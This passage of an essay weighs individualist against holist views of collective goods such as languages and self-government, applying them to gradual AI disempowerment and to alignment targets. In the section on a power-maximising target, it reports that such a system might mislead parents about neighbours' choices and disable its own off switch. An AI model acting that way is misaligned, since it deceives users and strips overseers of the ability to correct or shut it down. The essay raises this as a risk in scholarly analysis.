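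That sounds more like a loss to humanity as a whole, but whether it is one depends on what the potential was for. If people stay at 70 in an AI-run economy when they could have reached 90, each of them misses out on 20 points, and a welfarist can count that. The remark supports holism only if the potential would have been worth having even if it never made anyone's life better. Kulveit and colleagues don't take a position on this, and they say they aren't arguing about whether present institutions are ethical or just.

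### Three ways to lose power

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates three things people may mean when they say AI could disempower humanity. Domination is being under someone else's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life, for example because you can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a species, when humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

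In the second future, people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, at least if their lives go as well as before. Whether anyone dominates them depends on what makes power illegitimate. Bales describes a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. This coach doesn't dominate the players, and benevolent AI systems might be similar. But on a view Bales takes from Philip Pettit, a ruler with enough unchecked power dominates you even if he never uses it. Robert Sparrow applies this view to AI and argues that even a friendly AI would be our master.

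Disenfranchisement, as Bales defines it, has little to do with individuals. If one human dictator shaped civilization as he liked, humanity would keep its influence even though almost every human had lost theirs. If eight billion people shared control of civilization equally, Mira's share would be one part in eight billion, and she would hardly notice losing it. This may be why the loss seems to belong to humanity rather than to her or anyone else. But a person can have a much larger say in a town than in the course of history, and people who dread an AI-run future may be thinking of both kinds of influence.

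In one of Bales's examples, humans keep the Earth and run it well, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. People still govern themselves, speak their languages and write their songs, but they have no say in most of what happens in the galaxy. Bales doesn't settle whether this counts as disempowerment, partly because he thinks the answer depends on whether the outcome is bad. He suggests that it may matter whether the AI systems' civilization is morally good. Anyone who regrets this outcome must care about how much of the future humans control, because no language or form of self-government has disappeared.

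### Rich people with little say

Some people would argue that a prosperous, well-treated humanity with little power has lost nothing important. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and the share of income that goes to humans falls to 1 percent. If humans receive all the income today and the population stays the same, their average income will be ten times higher. It isn't obvious why they should mind that machines control the other 99 percent. Luxembourg has little influence on world history, and few people think its citizens are worse off for it.

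But Luxembourgers can vote out their government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers a future in which people are numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilization is going. It notes that we delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the rules and take authority back. It counts living people as permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence.

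Losing the means to take power back is a very good reason to worry about the second future in practice, since AI systems that treat people well today might not do so in a century. But that worry is about what could happen to individuals, and we have stipulated that everyone goes on faring equally well. Given that stipulation, it is much harder to dismiss the reply that nothing important is lost.

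Philosophers disagree about extinction along similar lines. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) uses the term "equivalence view" for the position that extinction is bad only because of how it comes about, through suffering and early death. On a further-loss view, it is also bad that humanity no longer exists, for instance because people will never finish projects that take many generations, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. People may likewise disagree about whether losing control of civilization is bad only if it hurts someone, or whether being without control is a loss in its own right.

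The comparison with extinction has limits. Extinction leaves nobody to be harmed, but Mira is still alive in the AI-run future, so an individualist has more ways to identify a loss. The AI systems might also finish the theory of the universe. Someone who regrets unfinished work would then have to say whether humans needed to finish it or whether it only needed to be finished, which depends on how much a thing's origin matters.

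### Rebuilding the wall

Pope Leo XIV (2026) describes what AI threatens partly in terms of the common good. *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI, retells the biblical story of Nehemiah, who returned to the ruins of Jerusalem and gave each family a section of the wall to rebuild. In his telling, the families rebuilt their relationships before they rebuilt the stones. Robots could have put up the same wall in a week, but the families would not have done anything together.

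Leo XIV writes that the common good is a "plus" that arises when people's efforts influence one another, and is more than the sum of individual benefits. He also rejects paternalistic management of society and wants decisions made as close as possible to the people they affect. He therefore thinks that aligning AI with human values won't be enough if only a few people choose the values. He says communities must be able to make choices and corrections themselves, rather than merely supervise a system whose standards others have set.

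This sounds like holism, but the same letter contains the sentence "It is individuals that matter". Leo XIV calls social movements and political ideologies worthless unless they help persons to flourish, and says that the "plus" both enriches the individual goods and goes beyond them. We can read him as describing an irreducibly social good that benefits the people who share in it. On that reading, families who receive a wall are worse off than families who build one, and the two futures aren't equal in welfare unless the families who receive a wall get something else to make up for it. To reach the holist's conclusion, we would have to add that the "plus" still matters when nobody is better off for it.

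### What each theory can say

Hedonists see no loss in the second future. Kulveit and colleagues warn of virtual worlds full of AI characters, and of drugs that make it easy to stay in a pleasant state of mind. A hedonist might welcome both if the pleasure lasted.

On a desire theory, Mira may need compensation if she wants humans to govern themselves, just as people who wanted the old language to survive needed it. But what people want depends on the culture they grow up in. Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Mira's grandchildren, raised by AI tutors, may not want to govern themselves.

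Those grandchildren might be less well off than they feel. Bales mentions that shaping what people want is one way of exercising power over them. A desire theorist could refuse to count desires that result from manipulation, and so deny that the futures are equal. But every generation shapes the desires of the next, so she would need to show that the tutors did something worse than parents and teachers do.

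Objective list theorists can say that autonomy, achievement and taking part in public life are good for a person. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) goes further and argues that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, which it defines as the capacity to determine the course of your own life. It recalls the argument that if slaves could be happy without autonomy, there was no reason to free them. If the paper is right, no amount of health or friendship could bring Mira back to 70 in a future that took away her autonomy.

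But AI systems could run the courts and the economy while leaving Mira free to choose her work, her friends and her beliefs. She would keep most of her autonomy in this sense and lose only her part in governing. Something else could more plausibly make up for that loss, since people often give up council seats to spend more time with their families.

The belief that groups can fare well or badly could favour either future. The town council is a group agent, and it fares badly if it aims to run the town and no longer can. A state might fare better with AI officials, because it could achieve its aims more reliably. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states could come to pursue their own survival and power without regard for people, and on a desire theory, such a state might be thriving. Someone who believes that groups can fare well therefore needs a further reason to care more about the council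 than about the state, and the obvious one is that the council is made up of people. Humanity isn't a group agent, so the same reasoning doesn't show that it fares badly in either future.

Believers in impersonal value can say that the second, AI-built future is worse although it is worse for no one, but their verdict should depend on what that future contains. AI systems might compose better music than people ever did, and might help parents pass on thousands of languages that would have died out in the first future. If beauty or linguistic diversity has impersonal value, the second future could be better. A holist who prefers the first has to explain why people making and governing things themselves is worth more than what AI systems could preserve or create.

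### The trouble with holding welfare equal

Suppose that in the first future, Mira's work on the council and singing with her neighbours are worth 8 points to her, and everything else in her life is worth 62. In the second future, she loses those 8 points but gains 8 from better health and more time with friends. If we object that she no longer has a say in how her town is run, we are counting the same loss twice, because it was already part of the 8 points she lost.

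We could answer that nothing can make up for those 8 points. Then the two futures can't be equal in welfare, and an individualist can fully explain why the second is worse. Or we could accept that Mira is as well off as before. In that case we have no objection on her behalf, and we could call the second future worse only if we believed in group welfare or impersonal value.

This difficulty also affects the lullaby singer, but in her case we only had to imagine swapping one language and one friendship for others. Here we have to imagine changing politics, work, education and art for everyone at once while still trusting that each person's life goes equally well, and few of us can do that. When people recoil from the AI-run future, they may be assuming that its inhabitants must be bored or humiliated, or that the machines will eventually turn on them. It would be sensible to suspect this of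 any real proposal, but these are ways for people to fare worse, and we are supposing that everyone fares equally well.

If the AI-run future is instead slightly better for everyone, giving each of eight billion people 1 extra point of welfare, a holist who adds collective goods to total welfare can prefer the first future only if they value human self-government and culture at more than 8 billion points. A similar choice could arise in practice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and subsidising human participation in key industries, and they expect that this would often mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. They favour this trade-off mainly because they expect people to suffer without these protections, but a holist might favour it even if nobody would suffer.

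You can also wrong someone without making her worse off, as when you read her diary and she never learns of it or suffers from it. So people in the second future might have a complaint even if their welfare is the same, and that complaint might belong to each of them rather than to humanity as a whole.

### The kind governor

Political philosophers have looked for this sort of complaint in benevolent colonial rule. Real colonial governments killed, robbed and degraded the people they ruled. To find out whether anything else was wrong with colonial rule, we can imagine an empire that governs an island so well that each islander fares just as well as they would under self-rule. Most of us still think the islanders should be free to govern themselves.

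"Decolonization and Self-Determination" (2015), by Anna Stilz, compares three explanations of why colonies had to become independent. The first is that the colonial powers governed them unjustly, which doesn't apply to our island. The second is that colonial subjects had no democratic representation. But the empire could fix that by annexing the island and giving every islander an equal vote in its parliament, where the islanders would always be a tiny minority. Stilz prefers the third explanation, that colonial subjects could not affirm as their own the institutions that governed them. She bases this on individuals' interests, so the wrong is done to persons. If faring well includes being governed by institutions you can affirm, the islanders are worse off in that respect, and the empire must have compensated them in some other way.

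In "What's Wrong with Colonialism" (2013), Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because of the relationship it creates, a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. Those terms can be unequal even if the islanders live well. Laura Valentini replies in "On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism" (2015) that she doubts colonialism involves a special wrong of this kind. If peoples aren't persons, we need to know why it matters that one people failed to treat another as an equal. An individualist can answer that the empire overrode each islander's political choices.

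A holist might offer a fourth explanation, that a self-governing people is good in itself and the empire destroyed one. To test this, suppose instead that the islanders invited the foreign administrators, vote every ten years on whether to keep them, and always decide to do so. Foreigners still make all the everyday decisions, but most of the wrong seems to be gone. This suggests that we objected to how the empire treated the islanders, not to the mere fact that they no longer ran the island. A holist could plausibly reply that the power to dismiss the administrators is the most important part of self-government, but that power also protects each islander from being ruled against her will.

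The analogy with AI is imperfect. An empire consists of people who treat the islanders as inferiors. If an AI system isn't a moral agent, living under it may be more like living with a harsh or mild climate than like having a master. Still, somebody usually chose the system's aims, and Leo XIV's complaint about a few people choosing everyone's values applies to them. If the AI systems are moral agents, Ypi's account may apply to them directly. Bales adds that if they also had moral status and outnumbered us, they might justly have more influence than we do, although this wouldn't make creating them a good idea.

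Consent is also harder to find when power shifts gradually. According to Kulveit and colleagues, each company, government and person may do what makes sense locally, so nobody ever decides to hand civilization over. Parents can lose a language they all want to keep in much the same way. A vote like the one we began with would be better, if later generations kept a real power to reverse it.

Suppose each generation is free to choose and leaves both government and songwriting to the machines. People are as well off as they would have been otherwise, and nobody rules them against their will. A holist can still say that the world is poorer because people no longer write their own songs. She said much the same about the village that gave up its language, a case without machines, and she needs the same reasons here.

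## Whether an AI told to promote individual welfare can protect collective goods

Suppose the villagers ask an AI system for advice before giving up their language. Its answer will depend partly on its alignment target, which is whatever its developers train or instruct it to promote or respect. If the target is the villagers' welfare, the system will tell them they lose nothing by changing languages. A holist will think this advice leaves something out, and may hope that a smarter system with better data would include it.

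### The same numbers in, the same score out

A system with a welfare target predicts each person's welfare in an outcome, then combines those numbers into a score. Suppose three villagers would have a welfare of 50, 60 and 70 if they kept their language, and exactly the same if they gave it up. Either way, the total is 180, the average is 60, and the worst-off person has 50. A more complicated rule, even one learned by a neural network, must also give both outcomes the same score, because it starts from the same three numbers.

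Better data would make each person's welfare number more accurate, but the language could still affect the score only by changing someone's number. The same holds if developers replace welfare with health, income or any other measure taken separately for each person.

If individual welfare would be the same whether or not the language survives, the system has no reason to protect the language. It would then have a reason to close the school that teaches it if the savings would raise one villager's welfare by 0.01.

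### A thousand speakers

Some failures look like this one but have a remedy. Imagine 1,000 people who speak an old language, each with an AI assistant that considers only its own user's welfare. Anyone who switches to the national language gains 1 point of welfare from better work. But each switch leaves fewer people to talk to in the old language and makes the village school harder to keep open, so each of the other 999 people loses 0.002 points. This includes people who have already switched, because they still like to use the old language with their relatives.

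Each assistant recommends switching, and each is right about its own user, who gains 1 point by switching whatever the others do. But when everyone has switched, each person has gained 1 point and lost 0.002 points for each of the 999 others, or 1.998 points in total. Everyone is 0.998 points worse off than at the start.

The damage is easy to miss at first. After 100 switches, the switchers are still 0.802 points ahead, while the other 900 people have each lost only 0.2. After 501 switches, the switchers have no net gain, and everyone else has lost 1.002. Even then, each remaining speaker would gain a point by switching.

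A single system that added up everyone's welfare would advise against the first switch, because one person would gain 1 point and the others would lose a total of 1.998. It might suggest that the speakers agree to stay together, or that the government support those who do. Reassurance alone might have been enough for the parents who each expected their neighbours to switch, but it wouldn't be enough here, because a person gains by switching even if she is certain that everyone else will stay.

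This joint target works because people are worse off. Now suppose that when everyone has switched, the government can afford a clinic that benefits each of them:

| Benefit of the clinic to each person | Overall change for each person | Advice of the separate assistants | Verdict of the joint welfare target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinic | −0.998 | Switch | Keep the language |
| 0.998 | 0 | Switch | No preference |
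| 1.1 | +0.102 | Switch | Switch |

Considering everyone together corrects the system's advice when there is no clinic. It doesn't help a holist who would keep the language even when the clinic makes up for its loss, because no individual is left with a loss for the system to count.

### What developers use now

Developers usually train their systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback rather than giving them a formula for welfare. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or increasingly another AI model, picks the better one. Researchers use many such choices to build a reward function that scores answers, then train the model to produce answers that score highly.

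*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 82 percent treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximisation. These figures probably overstate how common such practices are across the field, because the reviewers chose papers that cited four well-known works, including the pioneering papers on learning from human feedback.

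Smart and colleagues also report that most of the papers took an individual rather than a collective approach to values. This is one of their less reliable findings, because the reviewers agreed on that question only about 61 percent of the time, and their agreement was close to zero after correcting for chance. One paper that did study groups used groups of only four or five people.

Still, a preference between two answers doesn't measure anyone's welfare. A rater may choose the answer that encourages a family to keep its language because she thinks languages matter in themselves. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, point out that the mechanisms behind these methods are neutral between value systems. A model could therefore learn to favour collective goods from raters who favour them.

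The bigger obstacle is that raters usually judge one exchange at a time. If a father asks how to help his son speak better English, they will rightly prefer the answer that helps the boy. They don't have to consider what happens to the family's own language when a thousand other parents get the same help. A model trained on such ratings could lead people into the thousand speakers' problem even if every rater would be sorry to see the language disappear.

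*Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It lists values that Claude should weigh when they conflict, including individual wellbeing as well as the rule of law, justice systems, legitimate authority, political freedom and the protection of vulnerable groups. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider harms to society and whether a harm is reversible.

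This list is much broader than a welfare score, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to holism. An individualist can want Claude to respect courts because courts protect people. It also includes "People's autonomy and right to self-determination", which probably refers to individuals, though treaties use similar language about nations.

One passage in Anthropic's document does address the thousand speakers' problem. Anthropic says that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to avoid making people's views more alike. The same reasoning would give a system grounds to consider the combined effect of its advice to all the parents it talks with. A model may not actually do this, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

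OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for that company's models. The October 2025 version gives human safety and human rights the highest importance and rules out helping with crimes against humanity. Although these crimes are named for humanity, their victims are individual people, so an individualist can easily explain what is wrong with them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the document in August 2026, with changes about teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do.

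### Counting the goals people can reach

Other researchers draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests or preferences into one ranking. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should increase people's power, meaning how many different goals each person could achieve. The system doesn't try to find out what anyone wants, because people's wants change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

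To measure one person's power, the system estimates the probability that she would achieve each goal she might have if she tried. In the version that Heitzig and Potham tested, it squares these probabilities and adds them up to get a number *X*. Her power is the base-2 logarithm of *X*, measured in bits. Someone who can reliably achieve any of eight goals has an *X* of 8 and a power of 3 bits. Squaring gives more weight to reliability, so two goals that she is certain to achieve give an *X* of 2, while four goals that each have an even chance of success give an *X* of only 1.

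The system then combines everyone's power in a way that favours people who have little. At any given time, it aims to keep the sum of 1/*X* across all people as low as possible. Suppose two villagers each have two reliable options, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the first villager loses one of her options, her term rises from ½ to 1. The sum then stays above 1 however many options the second villager gains, so no gain of his can justify leaving her with only one.

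Promoting each person's power to achieve goals is an appealing way to protect individuals, but it protects a language only as far as the language gives people options. Suppose a villager can reliably achieve eight goals, which gives her 3 bits of power, and one of those goals is to spend her evenings talking with her neighbours in the old language. If the language dies but she can study in the city instead, she still has eight goals and 3 bits. If she gains two new goals in place of the one she lost, her power goes up. She may want to keep the language alive, but that goal counts no more than any other. If everyone has the same power with the language as without it, the two outcomes get the same score.

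Some of the behaviour that Heitzig and Potham expect would help communities anyway. A system with this target would tend to follow social norms, because people achieve more when they can rely on one another. It would also hesitate before doing something irreversible, since that takes away a choice people could make later. In one simple model where people make mistakes 10 percent of the time, it asks for confirmation twice before obeying.

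Other effects are less welcome. The system might mislead people about what others will do if this helped them achieve more. For example, it could tell each parent that all the neighbours had already decided to keep the language. It might also disable its own off switch if it expected to be very useful.

The evidence so far is slight. In Heitzig and Potham's experiment, a simulated robot in a small grid had to help one simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The method can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a toy world with one human, but we can learn little from this about how it would work in a village.

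Heitzig and Potham also warn that if their measure leaves out some important aspect of power, a system that maximises the measure too hard could make that aspect much worse. They therefore want the system to maximise only "softly", by sometimes choosing options that don't have the top score. Holists have a similar worry that a system that pushes hard for small gains in welfare may use up whatever the welfare score leaves out.

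### Flourishing, aspirations and practices

Several papers from 2026 argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim for AI. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to support "human and ecological flourishing" as well as avoid harm. They draw on research that describes flourishing in terms of health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. This list covers more than satisfied preferences, but every item describes how a person's life is going, so two outcomes would still tie if each person flourished equally in both. Ecological flourishing goes beyond individuals only if an ecosystem can itself fare well or badly.

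Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think that people's preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. They propose that every AI system should be competent and should pursue its users' goals accurately, honestly and lawfully. Above this "floor", systems can adapt to different values. Kazeev and Phan defend the rule of law because large-scale cooperation depends on it, a reason an individualist can share. An honest and competent assistant could help one family revive a language and help another stop using it.

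The most direct challenge comes from anthropology. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues that values arise in shared practices, so researchers can't simply infer them from individual behaviour and then optimise for them. Her example is Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men would bet a large part of a year's income, at even odds, on a bird that was plainly going to lose. Geertz found that they did this to show loyalty and protect their standing, but an observer who recorded only the bets would conclude that they were bad at gambling. An AI system that helped them place better bets would defeat that purpose.

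Schmer-Galunder also retells James Scott's account of scientific forestry. In the eighteenth century, German foresters began planting timber trees in neat rows and clearing away everything else. They got more wood at first, but the soil became poorer, storms and disease did more damage, and after several generations the forests were dying. She takes this as a warning against managing a complex system by a crude measure.

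Both examples support her criticism of crude measures, but neither requires holism. The foresters lost timber, the one thing they had been measuring, so looking further ahead would have given them a reason to stop. The gamblers would lose friends and respect, which matter to their welfare on most theories of welfare. In both cases, a system that understood people's interests properly would have a reason to leave the practice alone. Schmer-Galunder's conclusion goes further than these examples, since she wants to protect "what resists optimization", and developers who agree with her have to decide how to do that.

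### Asking people what they want to keep

One remedy is to ask people about collective goods directly. In the thousand speakers' case, everyone will say yes if the assistants ask, "Would you like to switch?" But if they ask, "Would you rather that everyone stayed or that everyone switched?", everyone who understands the figures will prefer that everyone stayed. The assistants would then know that their users want an agreement, which no assistant could have learned by watching what each user did.

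Asking people can also protect a good whose loss would leave no one worse off, which no welfare score can do. Suppose the clinic exactly makes up for the loss of the language, but the speakers still vote to keep it because they believe it matters in itself. A system that follows the vote will keep the language whether or not anyone is better off, because it treats the speakers' preferences as decisions and doesn't need to count them as part of their welfare.

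If outsiders' wishes count too, popular languages will do better than unpopular ones, which is the problem with external preferences. A second problem is that people may not reward what they say they want. Kazeev and Phan observe that users say they want honest AI but give high ratings to answers that agree with them. Similarly, a man may say that his language must survive but give his best ratings to an assistant that does everything in English. Perhaps he likes the idea of the language more than speaking it, or perhaps he is in the same position as the thousand speakers.

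Kazeev and Phan can side with what people say about accuracy because answers can be checked against facts. We have no comparable test for how much a language is worth, so a developer can't use one to choose between a man's words and his ratings.

The system may also influence the answers it collects, as the AI tutors might with Mira's grandchildren. Yet 53 percent of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed treated values as static. Asking people also doesn't protect a language whose speakers don't mind losing it. If they would all vote to switch, asking them gives the same result as adding up their welfare.

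### Putting a number on a language

A holist who wants to protect the language even then can add a separate term to the target. The system might maximise total welfare plus a bonus of 500 points if the language survives. If the clinic is worth 1.1 points to each person, switching would raise total welfare by only 102 points, so the system would try to keep the language even though switching would make everyone better off. The holist's ranking again conflicts with the Pareto principle, but now a machine acts on it.

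The developers first have to decide what counts as survival. Suppose they count a language as surviving as long as fifty children speak it at home. The system could meet that standard by paying fifty families to use a language they find tedious, or by discouraging their children from moving away. If the developers instead measure how closely people's speech matches old recordings, the system will treat teenage slang as damage. The foresters made the same kinds of mistakes, and a collective term is open to them just as a welfare score is.

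Then someone must choose the weight. With a weight of 100, the system would let the speakers switch to gain the 102 points, but with 500 it wouldn't. We can't work out which weight is right from facts about the language, and people who care about the language will disagree widely. A weight that seems modest for one village could also have enormous effects if the system applied it to thousands of languages and had the power to shape schools and jobs.

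It isn't obvious who should make these choices either. In practice the developers might, and Smart and colleagues quote a paper that already criticizes how a small group of AI researchers selects the values for current systems. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. A holist can fairly reply that developers who leave the term out have also made a choice, by giving the language a weight of zero. But a weight of zero, unlike a weight of 500, doesn't require anyone to live worse.

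Developers could avoid choosing a weight by making the language's survival a constraint. Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint. The system should be as useful as it can without deceiving anyone, however much good a lie would do. "Never let a language die" would be a bad constraint, since the system could satisfy it only by making people speak it. "Never pressure a community to give up its language" is much better. It limits what the system may do and leaves the speakers free, but it doesn't protect the language from the speakers' own choices.

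### Leaving the decision to the community

That constraint is close to the third remedy, which is to protect how communities make decisions and to keep those decisions reversible where possible. Schmer-Galunder wants affected communities to have the authority to interpret their own values. Laukkonen and colleagues want individuals and communities to choose their systems' goals, with many centres of oversight instead of one. Without having to measure the value of a language, a village could tell its assistants to use the old language with children, review the results after five years and change its mind.

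This would suit the thousand speakers well, as long as they decide together. It wouldn't help to ask each of them separately to confirm the choice, as Heitzig and Potham's system might, because each speaker could confirm twice and still gain a point by switching. They need a meeting or a vote, and some way to hold one another to the result.

But someone has to determine who belongs to the community. People who have moved to the city may want a vote, and so may young people who would bear most of the burden of staying. If the elders control the process, protecting it means protecting their power over everyone else. Kazeev and Phan raise a related objection to procedures in general, that if the participants have bad values, the procedure may simply endorse those values. A village could vote by a large majority to keep girls out of school because education draws them towards the other language.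 A developer who wants to rule this out needs limits that don't depend on the vote, and the obvious ones protect individuals.

Reversibility is also hard to define. A family that changes languages this year can change back next year, and by the time the last fluent speaker dies, which can't be undone, it is decades too late to ask for confirmation. A cautious system would have to watch for a point in between, such as the year when the last group of children learns the language at home. It could also make recordings, which would allow a later generation to revive some version of the language. Gradual disempowerment raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

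As Habermas saw, a community with a real choice may give up its language. A holist who thinks the language has value whatever its speakers want will then have to return to the separate term for collective goods and the question of how much weight to give it.

### The case for leaving the language out

An individualist would say that a tie between the villagers' two futures is the correct answer. She can agree that many AI systems neglect communities and still think the solution is to measure welfare better and consider everyone together. A joint target that gives proper weight to friendship, belonging and the freedom to use one's own language would protect most of the languages that people want to speak.

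She also has a practical reason to be wary of collective terms, since mistakes about them are hard to detect. If a system misjudges what is good for people, some of them will fare badly and can complain. If it gives a language too much weight, people may also fare badly, but the system can judge that the language matters more than their complaints. If it gives the language too little weight, it may be that no one suffers. People's experiences don't show what the right weight would have been in either case.

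People have often used the good of a nation or a faith to excuse harming its members. A powerful AI system that gave heavy weight to collective goods would always have a reason to do the same, and it might do so more consistently than any government. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use AI systems directly each month, so even slight pressure to keep up a tradition could reach many people who would rather leave it.

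The holist can answer that mistakes in the other direction may be permanent. If developers leave out a term for languages and later decide that languages have final value, they can change the target, but they can't bring back languages that have disappeared. This is a good argument for caution, and an individualist can accept a version of it because, as Nancy Dorian observed, descendants may wish that their parents had kept the language. The individualist therefore also has a reason to want the system to record the old stories and keep a school open for families who would use it. How much to spend on these depends on how likely anyone is ever to want them.
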